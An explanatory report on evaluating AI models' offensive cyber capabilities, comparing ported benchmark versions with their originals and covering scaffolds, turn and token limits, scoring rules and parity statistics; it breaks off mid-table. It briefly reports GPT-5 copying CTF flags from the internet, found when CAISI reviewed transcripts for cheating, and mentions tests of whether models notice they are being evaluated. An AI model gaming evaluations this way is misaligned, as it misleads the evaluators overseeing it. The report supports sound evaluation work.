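GPT-5 led DeepSeek V3.1 by 33.5 points on Cybench. That gap is too large to be explained by the small number of tasks, even allowing for the few flags that GPT-5 copied from the internet, which CAISI found when it later reviewed transcripts for cheating. The smaller gaps are much less certain. The standard errors in the 2024 reports were around six or seven points, so the 4.5-point difference between V3.1 and R1-0528 is weak evidence of which model is better at hacking.

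The scores in the CVE-Bench column come from a non-public version that combines some of the original tasks with some private ones. They are good for comparing the seven models with one another, but they are not comparable with the university group's published scores, and nobody outside CAISI can rerun this version.

Inspect remained useful to CAISI after Cybench dropped out of its main table. By May 2026, CAISI had replaced Cybench with CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult challenges it had assembled from a platform developed at Arizona State University. CAISI (2026) ran the new suite with Inspect's built-in agent, and controlled token budgets and agent scaffolds across its benchmarks to make the results comparable. It could then place 35 models on one scale using results from 16 benchmarks in several fields.

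Evaluators who share code can still run it with different settings. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had been giving agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while other evaluators had not. CAISI noticed the difference only by reading logs that others had published. It wants benchmark developers to state such conditions in their documentation, which would help with cyber suites too.

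The British and American institutes ran parallel tests in 2024, but in July 2026 they published one set of cyber results for Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and completed the whole attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Readers no longer have to reconcile two test suites. However, the institutes did not credit the joint results to shared code, and closer cooperation between their staff could also have produced them.

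### What users say they gain

Arcadia Impact asked users of Inspect Evals for statements to support a funding request, and several UK AISI staff provided them. Joe Skinner, another member of the cyber team, said the consistent infrastructure made it easier to keep experiments comparable. Schmatz said the collection also gives people examples to copy when they write new evaluations. Sid Black, who works on a different team, said the main benefit was being able to test models on a much wider range of evaluations and so make broader claims.

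Arcadia lists some uses for benchmarks besides publishing scores. Before a testing exercise, staff run a familiar benchmark on a new model to check that the infrastructure is set up correctly. If the model does far worse than expected, they can look for a faulty connection or a wrong setting before the exercise begins. During an exercise, they use known benchmarks to check whether a strange result is believable. Researchers also measure how much a new agent scaffold improves a model, or alter an evaluation to see whether the model can tell it is being tested.

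CAISI says that in 2026, before trusting its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions, to rule out mistakes in how it was running the model. A known cyber suite could serve the same purpose and would test more of the evaluation setup, since the sandbox and tools also have to work. But it would be slower, and a low score would have more possible causes.

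Users can also improve the framework. Art O'Cathain, a software engineer at UK AISI, said that bug reports and requests from people using Inspect Evals had helped guide Inspect's development. A university group that maintains its own separate code would get such reports only from users of its one benchmark.

These are informed accounts from people who use the tools at work, but supporters of a funding request are unlikely to say much about the drawbacks. None of them timed the work with and without a shared port. Other users told Arcadia that they still repeat quality checks on the ports, which reduces the time saved.

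### Apollo Research's decision to switch

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives a more balanced account, because Apollo already had a working framework to give up. Apollo is an outside evaluator best known for testing whether models deceive their users, and it had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own software. After a three-month trial, it decided to build all new evaluations in Inspect and retire the old framework. Its reasons concern evaluations in general, not cyber ports in particular.

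Apollo's strongest reason for moving to Inspect was that it had found it painful to port its evaluations for partners who used other frameworks. It hoped that Inspect would become the usual format for sharing evaluations, so that nobody would need to do this again. Moving to Inspect would not have reduced Apollo's porting work if its partners had all stayed with their own software.

Apollo also wanted to stop duplicating work on problems that every evaluator has, such as building secure sandboxes and running many tasks at once. It expected Inspect to gain features that would take its own staff months to build. It thought a common framework would make methods easier to discuss with other teams, because they could compare code directly.

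However, Apollo would lose control over design. It had put more weight on type safety (catching certain programming errors before the code runs) in its own framework than Inspect's developers had in theirs. Software for everyone also tends to be more complicated than software for one team, and so harder to debug. New features might take longer to arrive, since outside maintainers have their own priorities.

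Apollo estimated that migrating its existing evaluations might take weeks and would introduce new bugs. A group with only a few evaluations and no need to share them could reasonably decide against migrating. But Apollo expected to keep building evaluations for years, so it had longer to make up the time spent.

The trial settled some of these doubts. Apollo ran evaluations at scale and met various problems, but none that it considered fundamental. Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and they added many features by the morning after Apollo asked for them. This reassured Apollo about slow development, although developers can give a few early users more attention than they can give a large user base. Because Apollo was confident that the team would maintain the software for at least a few years, it expected the migration to be worth the weeks it would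 take.

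## Why does a ported benchmark give different scores from the original?

A port can score a model differently from the original even when nobody has made a mistake, because a score depends on much more than the tasks and the model. The usual causes are:

- the task set, when porters leave out, repair or replace tasks
- the agent scaffold, including its tools and how much of the session it remembers
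- the prompt, including any hints and the format in which the model has to write its commands
- the limits on turns, messages, tokens, money or wrong submissions
- the scoring rule, which decides what counts as a success and how repeated attempts combine
- the environment, such as installed software, timeouts and internet access
- the model version, because companies retire models and porters then have to test newer ones

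Scores also vary by chance because an agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice. Several factors usually change at once, so readers can seldom tell from two published scores which one caused the difference. For InterCode-CTF, a suite of 100 high-school hacking tasks, almost all of these factors changed.

### InterCode-CTF, from 30% to 94%

In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini Ultra 1.0, the largest of Google's first Gemini models, had solved 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks, or 30%. In February 2026, the maintainers of the Inspect port ran newer models once on its 78 tasks. According to UK AISI's documentation for the port, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 89.7%, which works out to 73 and 70 tasks. The maintainers also tried Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but gave up because many of its attempts had not finished after 40 minutes.

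The old percentage is uncertain because DeepMind gives two different counts of the tasks it excluded from the original 100. If it excluded 19, the 24 successes are 29.6% of the remaining 81 tasks. If it excluded 26, they are 32.4% of the remaining 74. Counting the excluded tasks as failures lowers the score to 24%. The headline result is probably based on 81 tasks, because exactly 19 of the tasks in the appendix need the internet.

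The new scores cover yet another set of tasks. Of the port's 78 tasks, 71 are also in the version in DeepMind's appendix. Opus failed five of the 78, so it solved between 66 and 71 of the shared tasks (93% to 100%), depending on how many of its failures were among the other seven. GPT-5.1 failed eight, at least one of which must be a shared task, so it solved between 63 and 70 of the 71.

Gemini Ultra solved only 24 tasks in total, so Opus solved at least 42 more of the shared tasks than Ultra did. The choice of denominator matters when comparing two similar models, but it can't explain a gap this large.

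Other groups have used other versions of the suite. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, got 91 of the tasks working, while Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, kept 90. Palisade Research kept 85 for *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. When Palisade ran GPT-4 with an agent modelled on Yang and colleagues' original, it solved 40 tasks, the same number as in the original paper. The score rose from 40% to 47% because Palisade divided by 85 tasks instead of 100.

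Excluding tasks especially affects scores in small categories. Yang and colleagues' agent failed all four of the suite's binary-exploitation tasks, which involve attacking a compiled program. Palisade kept only one of those four tasks, and its best agent scored 100% in the category by solving it.

### Why nobody can separate the model from the port

Suppose S(model, set-up) is the score of a model in a given set-up. The gap between the two InterCode-CTF results then has two parts:

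S(Opus, port) − S(Ultra, original) = [S(Opus, port) − S(Ultra, port)] + [S(Ultra, port) − S(Ultra, original)]

The first bracket is the improvement from the older model to the newer one, and the second is the effect of the port. Both contain S(Ultra, port), the old model's score in the new code, which the maintainers couldn't measure because Google had retired the Gemini 1.0 models. The total is about 64 points, but nobody can now find out how much of it comes from the newer model and how much from the port.

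Running Opus in DeepMind's original set-up would give a different split. It would show the port's effect on Opus, which might be quite unlike its effect on Ultra. A cleaner interface could greatly help a weak model that often garbles its commands but might barely help a strong one.

Google's later results suggest that better models would have raised the score considerably even without the port. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 InterCode-CTF tasks. However, Google had also changed its set-up. In the tests for *Gemini* (2023), which covers the first generation of models, the model had a Bash shell. The later agent could also run Python scripts, was prompted to plan, and was credited with solving a task if any one of several attempts succeeded. Google's own rise from 30% to 97% therefore has several causes too. Scores this high also leave too little room to show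 small differences between Google's code and the port.

A newer model may also have seen some of the answers during training. When Palisade told its agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, the agent still got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which may just mean the tasks were easy. Palisade suspected that part of the suite was in the GPT models' training data but couldn't confirm it.

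### How much the scaffold can change

Three papers from 2024 show how quickly InterCode-CTF scores rose as people built better agents. Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind reported 29% (the same 24 of 81, rounded down), Abramovich and colleagues 72% with an agent called EnIGMA, and Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade 95%. Palisade concluded that earlier studies had not brought out everything the models could do. These scores are now out of date, and the three groups changed more than the scaffold.

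| Group | Tasks solved | Model | Attempts and limits | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 24 of 81 | Gemini Ultra 1.0 | UK AISI's summary gives no figure | Bash shell |
| Abramovich and colleagues | 72 of 100 | A leading commercial model | One attempt, up to $3 per task | Interactive tools |
| Palisade | 81 of 85 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | Best of five attempts, 30 turns each | Bash and Python, no interactive tools |

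Part of Palisade's lead over EnIGMA comes from leaving out 15 tasks that Palisade considered unsolvable. If EnIGMA solved none of them, its 72 successes are 85% of the remaining tasks, and the lead shrinks from 23 points to about 11. Palisade's agent also had five attempts at each task, which probably accounts for some of the remaining gap.

Palisade's tests with GPT-4o are better evidence about the scaffold, because the model stayed the same. With the agent modelled on the original, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks (31%) in a single attempt and 43 (51%) within ten attempts. With a ReAct agent, which writes out its reasoning before each action, it solved 83%, still with ten turns per attempt. Extra attempts can't explain the whole increase, because ten attempts took the older agent only to 51%.

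That comparison still combines several changes. The newer agent could see its whole session, while the older one saw only the last five exchanges. The newer agent also received up to 3,500 characters of each command's output, compared with 500 before, and had more hacking tools installed. To find out which parts mattered most, Palisade changed one thing at a time in its best agent.

| Change to Palisade's best agent | Tasks solved out of 85 | Kind of cause |
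|---|---|---|
| No change | 81 | |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for reasoning and actions | 71 | Model |
| Original method of extracting commands from text | 73 | Scaffold |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | Limit |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | Environment |
| No extra software packages | 78 | Environment |
| No planning step | 78 | Scaffold |
| GPT-4o instead of o1-preview for planning | 79 | Model |

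The agent solved eight fewer tasks when it went back to the original method of extracting commands from text, almost as large a drop as from switching to a much smaller model. The Inspect port replaced this method with tool calls, so that change could plausibly have moved some models' scores by several points. The differences of two to four tasks are weaker evidence and may be partly luck. However, the agent was close to a perfect score and had five attempts to make up for any handicap, so these differences might otherwise have been larger.

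The CyberGym port allows a more direct comparison because its maintainers ran a model that was also in the original paper. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 11.6% of the 1,507 tasks in UK AISI's run of the port, while the paper reports 9.4% with its best scaffold. Both runs used the same difficulty level, and their step limits were meant to match. The gap of about 33 tasks is roughly two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent samples, so it is probably not just luck. The port's agent had no internet access, which should have lowered its score if it had any effect. The scaffold is therefore the most likely explanation, although the sandbox's preinstalled tools could also have helped.

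Two scaffolds can also reach similar scores by solving different tasks. In the original CyberGym paper, four scaffolds running GPT-4.1 had similar success rates, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. Some of that gain is due to chance, because four runs of the same scaffold would also solve more tasks between them than any single run. Still, an evaluator who compares only the totals could fail to notice that the ported version fails many of the tasks the original agent solved.

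For recent models, the clearest tests of the scaffold's effect alone come from outside cybersecurity. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A gap of 9.5 percentage points would matter in most comparisons between leading models.

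*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a smaller experiment on 15 customer-service tasks, in which only the agent strategy changed. The strategy moved a model's score by up to four tasks and changed how the models ranked. But one model's score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks, when it was rerun with identical settings. Chance could therefore account for about half of the largest strategy effect. Many cyber suites are also small, so single runs of a port and the original may give different scores even if the code is equivalent.

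### Prompts and command formats

Changing a prompt's wording may affect scores less than changing the required answer format. In the joint exercise by government institutes, two added reasoning instructions had no significant effect. But Apart Research found large format effects with *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, where models had to mark their commands in a particular way. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in XML rather than JSON. Claude 3 Opus was much less sensitive to the format.

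A model's score can depend on the format it has to use for commands, probably because a badly formatted command can waste a turn or fail to run even when the model has the right idea. The Inspect port of 3CB replaced the original formats, including JSON, with tool calls. This could raise GPT-4o's score compared with the JSON version and leave Claude 3 Opus's about the same. If so, no single correction would convert the paper's scores into the port's.

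A port can also change the hints in the prompt. In four of DeepMind's 13 in-house tasks, hints direct the agent to short lists of likely passwords. UK AISI's port includes these hints by default, as DeepMind's paper did, but users can turn them off. Without them, an agent may waste its turns on a much longer list, so the same model could score lower on the same tasks.

### Limits on turns, tokens and money

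A tight turn limit can make an agent fail a task it has already solved. Palisade found that agents often discovered the flag within InterCode-CTF's original ten turns but had no turn left to submit it. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 30 turns on three CTF suites, success rates increased, although each extra turn helped less than the one before.

Some evaluators limit spending instead of turns. EnIGMA could spend up to $3 on each task, while Zhuo and colleagues gave their modified version 40 turns. With a spending limit, a cheap model gets more turns than an expensive one, so a price cut alone could raise a model's score. A turn limit avoids this, but it counts a one-line command the same as a long script.

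The effect of a limit also depends on how well the model can use a larger budget. The two models in the joint exercise gained almost nothing when the testers doubled their budget to 5 million tokens. By contrast, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers models released up to November 2025, reports that agents solved about 8% of a selection of the Institute's private tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. The agents also had a tool for condensing their earlier work, without which they might have lost track of it.

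In later tests, UK AISI found that the latest models scored higher still with budgets above 100 million tokens. Copying an old limit exactly may therefore reproduce the original test but badly underestimate what a new model can do. The InterCode-CTF port's limit of 50 messages allows more steps than the original's ten turns, but recent models keep making progress on harder tasks far past that limit.

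### One success in ten

When an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its expected score from the same ten runs is 20% if a port averages them, but 89% if the port accepts a single success.

Without results for each task, nobody can convert a suite's average score per attempt into the share of tasks solved at least once in several attempts, or the reverse. An average of 20% could mean that the agent has a 20% chance on every task, in which case it should solve about 89% of them at least once in ten attempts. It could also mean that the agent always solves one task in five and never solves the rest, in which case it would score 20% by either measure.

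Palisade's results are in between. GPT-4 solved 47% of the tasks in one attempt. If every task had been equally hard, ten attempts would have raised the score to over 99%, but it reached only 62%. The agent probably failed most of the remaining tasks because they were too hard for it, rather than because of bad luck.

An evaluator who keeps the result of every attempt can apply either rule later. If an agent made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success is:

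1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in ten attempts, the formula gives 20% for one attempt, 78% for five and 100% for ten. The last figure is 100%, not 89%, because the evaluator already knows that two of the ten attempts succeeded. Wei and colleagues used this formula and also listed how many attempts earlier studies had allowed. Cybench allowed three, the British and American tests of o1 allowed ten, and Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed 30. "Solved" therefore means quite different things in these works.

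Ports don't always keep the original rule:

- DeepMind accepted one success in ten for its in-house tasks, but Inspect takes the mean of the port's ten attempts unless the task's code or the user sets another rule.
- The 3CB port keeps the paper's rule of one success with any prompt. However, Apart Research also published completion rates, which show how often the attempts succeeded.
- The InterCode-CTF port reports simple accuracy, and the February 2026 results came from one attempt per task. Google's 74 of 76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the best of several attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with Opus's 73 of 78.

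Several of these causes can overlap, as they do in the 3CB port. Its documentation compares GPT-4o's success rate of 81.8% in the port with 73% in the paper, and warns that the two are not directly comparable because the prompts and communication formats differ. The scoring rules also differ, since the 73% is an average of completion rates, while the 81.8% is the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved with at least one prompt in a single repeat.

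The tasks differ too, even though the paper and the port each have 11 public ones. Nine of the port's tasks match descriptions in the paper. The other two, a Python exercise about factorials and a task about navigating GitHub, aren't in the paper's list. The port lacks two of the paper's public tasks, one about adding a login key to another machine and one about downloading a large file over a slow connection.

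The paper's results also cover four private challenges, which Apart withheld because they were the hardest. If the 73% is an average over all 15 challenges and GPT-4o scored 50% on those four, it averaged about 81% on the other 11. Leaving out the hard tasks could therefore explain the entire gap without any fault in the port. The gap is also weak evidence of a real difference, because the port's score has a standard error of 11.6 points.

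### When a difference is an error

A difference is an error if the port does something that its makers did not intend, or if it makes a task impossible to solve. For example, the 3CB port once passed each challenge's turn limit to a setting that limits the number of submissions. The maintainers corrected this in May 2026. In April, they had fixed a fault that made the CyberGym port test the wrong attack file, and they declared all earlier results from that port invalid.

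A difference is legitimate if the porters chose it for a reason and told users about it. The right scoring rule, for example, depends on the attack. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker studying a copy of a program can start again as often as necessary, so it is realistic to count a task as solved if any of many attempts succeeds. An attacker guessing passwords on a live website may lock the account after a few failures, so a single attempt would be a fairer test.

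A port's score can also depend on how it counts refusals. Apart Research counted refusals as failures in 3CB, where the o1 models scored poorly partly because safety filters stopped them. Generality Labs' port of ExploitBench, the suite of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, handles refusals differently depending on its settings. The default settings treat an attempt that never reaches the grader as an error, while the "original" settings give it zero if the agent finished normally.

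How a benchmark scores refusals can noticeably change the average. Suppose a model averages 8 of 16 points on 36 of the 41 flaws and refuses to work on the other five. Its average is 8.0 if the refusals are left out and about 7.0 if they count as zero. The higher score is better for estimating what the model could do if someone got past its refusals, and the lower one is better for estimating what an ordinary user would get from it.

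Offering both sets of settings is a good solution because users can choose a modern test or a closer comparison with the original. The two sets also differ in their scaffolds, timeouts and number of attempts. But even the "original" settings run on newer, hardened images, and Generality Labs warns that they don't reproduce the historical environment exactly. Measuring how closely any port matches its original requires tests that hold the model and agent fixed.

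Most of the changes in the InterCode-CTF port are legitimate by this standard. The maintainers documented the Python tool, the new prompt and the tasks they left out, and all three make sense for testing current models. Keeping task 59 is more doubtful. Palisade excluded it in 2024 because the information on a website no longer matched the stored flag, but the port still includes it. If the mismatch remains, no agent can solve the task honestly, and the error lowers every model's score by 1.3 percentage points.

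## How is agreement between a port and the original tested?

The quick way to check a port is to run a model on it and compare the score with a published one. A parity experiment takes more work because it requires running the same model and agent on both the original code and the port. Inspect Evals has mostly relied on quick checks, while Harbor, the framework first written for Terminal-Bench, requires parity experiments. The choice matters most for small cyber suites, where a quick check can easily miss a serious fault or raise a false alarm.

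### The 5% rule

In 2025, contributors to Inspect Evals ran a leading model on part of each new port and compared the score with a reference result. Abbas and colleagues required an investigation if the two differed by more than 5%. Differences this large were fairly common because papers leave out settings such as the temperature or the exact model endpoint (the address that determines which version of a model answers). Without those settings, a contributor could not easily tell a fault in the port from a difference in set-up.

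Cost weakened the check further. Contributors were supposed to run the full dataset where they could, but often ran a random subset, capped at $100 or at 10 to 20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledged that this added noise and could miss rare but important cases. If an agent solves none of the tasks in the subset and the published score is also close to zero, a completely broken port will seem to match the original, so contributors had to read the logs instead. They also had to repeat the manual tests whenever a port's code changed.

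The rule doesn't say whether 5% means percentage points or a share of the reference score. The CyberGym port passes on the first reading and fails on the second, because GPT-4.1's score in UK AISI's run was 2.2 points higher than in the paper, or about 24% higher. Counting in points is very lenient when scores are this low, because a model could solve half as many tasks in the port as in the original and the port would still pass. The calculations below still use points because that is the more lenient reading.

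Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, as of 2026, sets no fixed percentage for agreement. Under the guide, contributors should compare their results with a reference implementation, if one exists, and document any discrepancies and their causes. Inspect Evals' evaluation report template lists the port's score, the reference score, their difference and the standard error. This is an improvement, but the budget is smaller than before. Contributors run either the whole dataset or $5 of compute per model, whichever is cheaper. If a CTF task costs $3, which was EnIGMA's spending limit, $5 covers only one task.

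Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* added two requirements that don't depend on matching a score. Contributors had to submit a report on whether the dataset and scorer measure what the benchmark's name implies and, for each model, an analysis of the transcripts of up to 100 randomly chosen attempts. These checks could reveal a broken tool even when the port's total score matches the original's. Inspect Evals has since stopped accepting new ports as code, so these rules now matter mainly for the ports it already holds.

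### What the rule can detect on 39 tasks

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task in the Cybench port. The standard error of its score, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 39) ≈ 0.08

The standard error for the full suite is 8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 16 points in either direction. A 10 to 20% subset has only four to eight tasks and a standard error of 18 to 25 points.

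The table below gives the chance that a port passes a 5-point check against a reference score of exactly 50%. The faithful port has the same 50% success rate as the original, while the faulty port's is 40%.

| Tasks run | Standard error at 50% | Faithful port passes | Faulty port passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 38% | 35% |
| 8 | 18 points | 27% | 23% |
| 39 | 8 points | 48% | 24% |
| 385 | 2.5 points | 95% | 2% |

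With four or eight tasks, the check barely distinguishes a faithful port from one that lowers the agent's score by 10 points. Only one possible score lies within 5 points of 50%, so the agent has to solve exactly half of the tasks for the port to pass. Even with all 39 tasks, the faithful port fails slightly more often than it passes, and the other port passes about a quarter of the time. Either result is therefore weak evidence about whether a port is sound.

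The rule works much better on a large suite. A 20% subset of CyberGym has about 300 tasks, and at a score of 10% its standard error is under 2 points. But most cyber suites that evaluators port have 11 to 100 tasks, and some of those tasks are expensive to run.

### Comparing results task by task

The reference score is uncertain too, especially if it comes from a single run. Abbas and colleagues give two formulas for comparing scores, drawing on a 2024 paper by Evan Miller of Anthropic. They use the formulas to compare two models on one benchmark, but these work equally well for comparing one model's scores on two versions of a benchmark.

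The unpaired formula treats the two sets of results as independent:

SE(unpaired) = √(SE(original)² + SE(port)²)

If both standard errors are 8 points, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points. The 95% confidence interval is then the observed difference plus or minus about 22 points (1.96 standard errors).

The paired formula starts from the difference on each task. If dᵢ is the port's result on task i minus the original's, SD(d) is the standard deviation of those differences, and N is the number of tasks, then:

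SE(paired) = SD(d) / √N

Suppose an agent attempts the same 39 tasks once in each version, with these results:

| | Port: solved | Port: failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original: solved | 16 | 4 |
| Original: failed | 1 | 18 |

The agent solves 20 of the 39 tasks in the original and 17 in the port, a drop of 7.7 points. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 11.3 points and a 95% interval from −30 to +14. The paired formula uses dᵢ, the port score minus the original score on task i, which is −1 on four tasks, +1 on one and 0 on the other 34. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.354, so the standard error is 0.354/√39, or 5.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from −19 to +3.

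Pairing halves the standard error here because most tasks are either easy in both versions or hard in both. The variance of a difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the unpaired formula leaves out the last term, so pairing removes more uncertainty when the two sets of results are more strongly correlated.

The example still doesn't prove that the port has a fault. Only the five tasks with different results count as evidence about the gap, and if the versions were equivalent, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5% of the time. But the maintainers know which five logs to read first. If those logs showed that the same missing program caused all four of the port's extra failures, they would reveal a fault that the statistics alone could not confirm.

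Comparing the port and the original task by task requires the original's result on every task, but papers often report only an average. If the model is still available, someone can rerun the original benchmark to get the missing results. If the company has retired the model, as Google did with the one in the first InterCode-CTF comparison, this is possible only if someone saved the results for each task.

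### How many attempts each task needs

Repeating each task reduces the effect of luck, but every repeat costs money. To choose the number of epochs, Abbas and colleagues ran 100 random samples ten times each and calculated two quantities. E[σᵢ²] is the average variance between repeated attempts at the same task. Var(x̄) is the variance between the tasks' average scores. The number of epochs, K, is large enough when:

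E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

At that point, luck on individual attempts adds little compared with the differences between tasks, so further repeats are poor value.

If an agent always solves 13 of Cybench's 39 tasks, never solves another 13, and solves the rest half the time, the average variance within a task is 0.083 and the variance between tasks is 0.167. With one epoch, the within-task variance is half the between-task variance. Averaging over five epochs reduces it to a tenth, which most evaluators would probably accept. Five attempts were also about enough in the joint exercise by government institutes.

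This method works for estimating how well a model does on a certain kind of task, but it can lead to too few attempts in a parity experiment. When the port and the original use the same tasks, pairing cancels the differences between tasks. Most of the remaining error comes from chance variation between attempts, so more attempts keep reducing it. For the imaginary agent above and a faithful port, the standard error of the paired difference is 6.5 points with one attempt per task on each side, 2.9 with five and 2.1 with ten. Seven attempts per task on each side would bring the 95% margin just below 5 points, but would require 546 attempts in total, far more than a $100 cap would normally allow.

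### How Harbor tests its ports

In September 2026, Shi and colleagues described a stricter procedure for checking their Harbor ports. They first run each benchmark's reference solutions, all of which should pass, and document any exceptions. They then run the original and the port, normally three times each, with the same agent, model, tools, prompt template and settings. For each, they report the mean with its standard error, calculated from the spread between runs. A port passes if the two means agree within a margin consistent with those errors. If it fails, they debug it and run it again.

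Every port also goes through three stages of review. An automated reviewer checks the code, documentation and reference-solution run. One to three trained reviewers then check the adaptation, environment and parity results. Finally, the team lead approves the harder design decisions. A port that fails at any stage goes back to its contributor.

The main practical difficulty is finding an agent that runs on both the original benchmark and the port. Some original benchmarks already use an agent that Harbor supports. If a benchmark only sends prompts to a model, the testers copy its code and add an agent to the copy. If a benchmark comes with its own unusual agent, they rebuild that agent in Harbor.

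For benchmarks that are costly to run, Shi and colleagues test only a subset and record which tasks it contains. They prefer a random sample balanced by difficulty or topic, or an official short version, but sometimes pick the tasks by hand. They also checked several Harbor ports indirectly, by comparing the original benchmark with an older Terminal-Bench port and then comparing that port with the Harbor one. Small differences in the same direction could add up over the two steps.

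### How close the scores were

The paper's parity tables give percentage scores for both the original and the Harbor port of 58 benchmarks. The median gap is about half a point, and 55 of the 58 gaps are no larger than 2 points. Harbor's score is lower on 26 benchmarks, higher on 21 and identical on 11, so porting doesn't seem to push scores consistently in one direction. Only one of the 58 benchmarks tests hacking, so this evidence comes mainly from outside cybersecurity. Still, it shows that a careful port can score very close to the original when the agent and model stay the same.

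The tables show results after debugging, so they make the agreement look somewhat better than it is. If a team reruns a port until it passes, some ports will pass by luck. The pass criterion is also easier to meet when scores are noisy. On FrontierCS, a set of hard programming problems, the original scored 68.9% and the port 53.4%. This 15.5-point gap is about one standard error, because the test covered ten tasks and scores varied widely between runs. On USACO, a much larger set of programming-contest problems, a 2.7-point gap is nearly two standard errors, which is stronger evidence of a real difference.

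Evaluators could avoid this by choosing an acceptable gap in advance and requiring the whole confidence interval to lie inside it. With a 5-point limit, ACE-Bench, a 973-task test of tool use, would easily pass because its interval runs from about −2 to +1 points, while FrontierCS would fail by a wide margin.

The choice of model can also hide faults. For SWE-smith, a set of programming tasks, the testers used Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 0% on both the original and the port. Many of the other tests used small models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which saves money. But if a port makes a difficult task impossible, the fault will only show up with a model that can solve the original task.

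Two versions can also agree because they have the same flaw. Harbor's port of MMAU, an audio understanding benchmark, produced the same score as the version it was compared with, 56.6%, but a later audit found that agents received a text transcript instead of the audio. Presumably the testers had used the transcript in both versions.

### The parity result for CyberGym

CyberGym is the only cybersecurity benchmark in the paper's catalogue of 93 ports. The other benchmark in the catalogue's safety and security group, StrongReject, tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Its original and ported versions both produced a score of 95.0%.

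Shi and colleagues compared the original CyberGym with its port using the open-source agent OpenHands and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent scored 64.0% on the original, with a standard error of 4.0 points, and 66.0% on the port, with a standard error of 2.5. Each score comes from five runs of ten tasks, so the agent succeeded in 32 of 50 attempts on the original and 33 of 50 on the port.

This result is encouraging, but it can't rule out a fairly large difference. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 4.7 points and a 95% interval from about −7 to +11, and the true interval is probably wider because there were only five runs. Three of the runs used the standard difficulty level and the other two gave the agent more information, so the standard errors include differences in difficulty that affected both sides equally. Pairing the runs by difficulty level would remove that part of the noise.

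The ten tasks are also less than 1% of the suite's 1,507. A full test would need two container images for each task, or 3,014 in total, which take up roughly 10 terabytes. For the same reason, the team ran the reference solutions only on these ten tasks, and all of them passed. This experiment can't rule out a fault that affects, say, one task in 20. If each task had a 5% chance of being faulty, ten randomly chosen tasks would all be sound about 60% of the time.

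### Does the scaffold matter enough to worry about?

Shi and colleagues also compared the effects of models and agent scaffolds, which their paper calls harnesses, on scores. They ran each of eight models with a common scaffold, Terminus-2, and with its maker's own scaffold (Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's). They then fitted a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a baseline, effects for the AI model and the scaffold, an adjustment for the benchmark's difficulty, and random error.

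On a scale from 0 to 1, the model effects spanned 0.451, from GPT-5 nano (lowest) to Gemini 3.1 Pro (highest). The scaffold effects spanned 0.087, from Terminus-2 to Codex. By this measure, the choice of model mattered about five times as much as the choice of scaffold, so a very weak model should still score below a very strong one on a port with a new scaffold.

However, 0.087 is 8.7 percentage points, more than the 5% rule allows. A port that replaces the original agent could easily fail that check even if its tasks and scorer match the original exactly.

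The wide range for models also depends on including some very weak ones. Among GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, the model effects span 0.106, hardly more than the scaffold effects. Evaluators ranking the leading models therefore have to treat the scaffold as a serious source of error.

An average over 54 benchmarks can hide much larger effects on individual ones. On ResearchCodeBench, where agents write code from research papers, every GPT and Gemini model scored below 1% with Terminus-2 but between 42% and 87% with its own developer's scaffold. A gap that large looks more like an incompatibility than a difference in agent quality. On the ten CyberGym tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 16 of 30 attempts with Terminus-2 and 23 of 30 with Codex. That difference may be partly luck, because GPT-5 mini scored the same with both scaffolds.

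The analysis can't measure how much porting changes a score because every result in it came from Harbor. A port may also change the scorer, the limits, the task set or the software in the sandbox, and the statistical model has no term for any of these. The relevant evidence on porting comes from the parity experiments, which cover ten tasks from cyber suites.

### Which cyber ports have a published comparison

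Harbor's CyberGym result is a real parity experiment, though a small one. The comparisons for Inspect ports change more than the framework.

| Port | Published comparison | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
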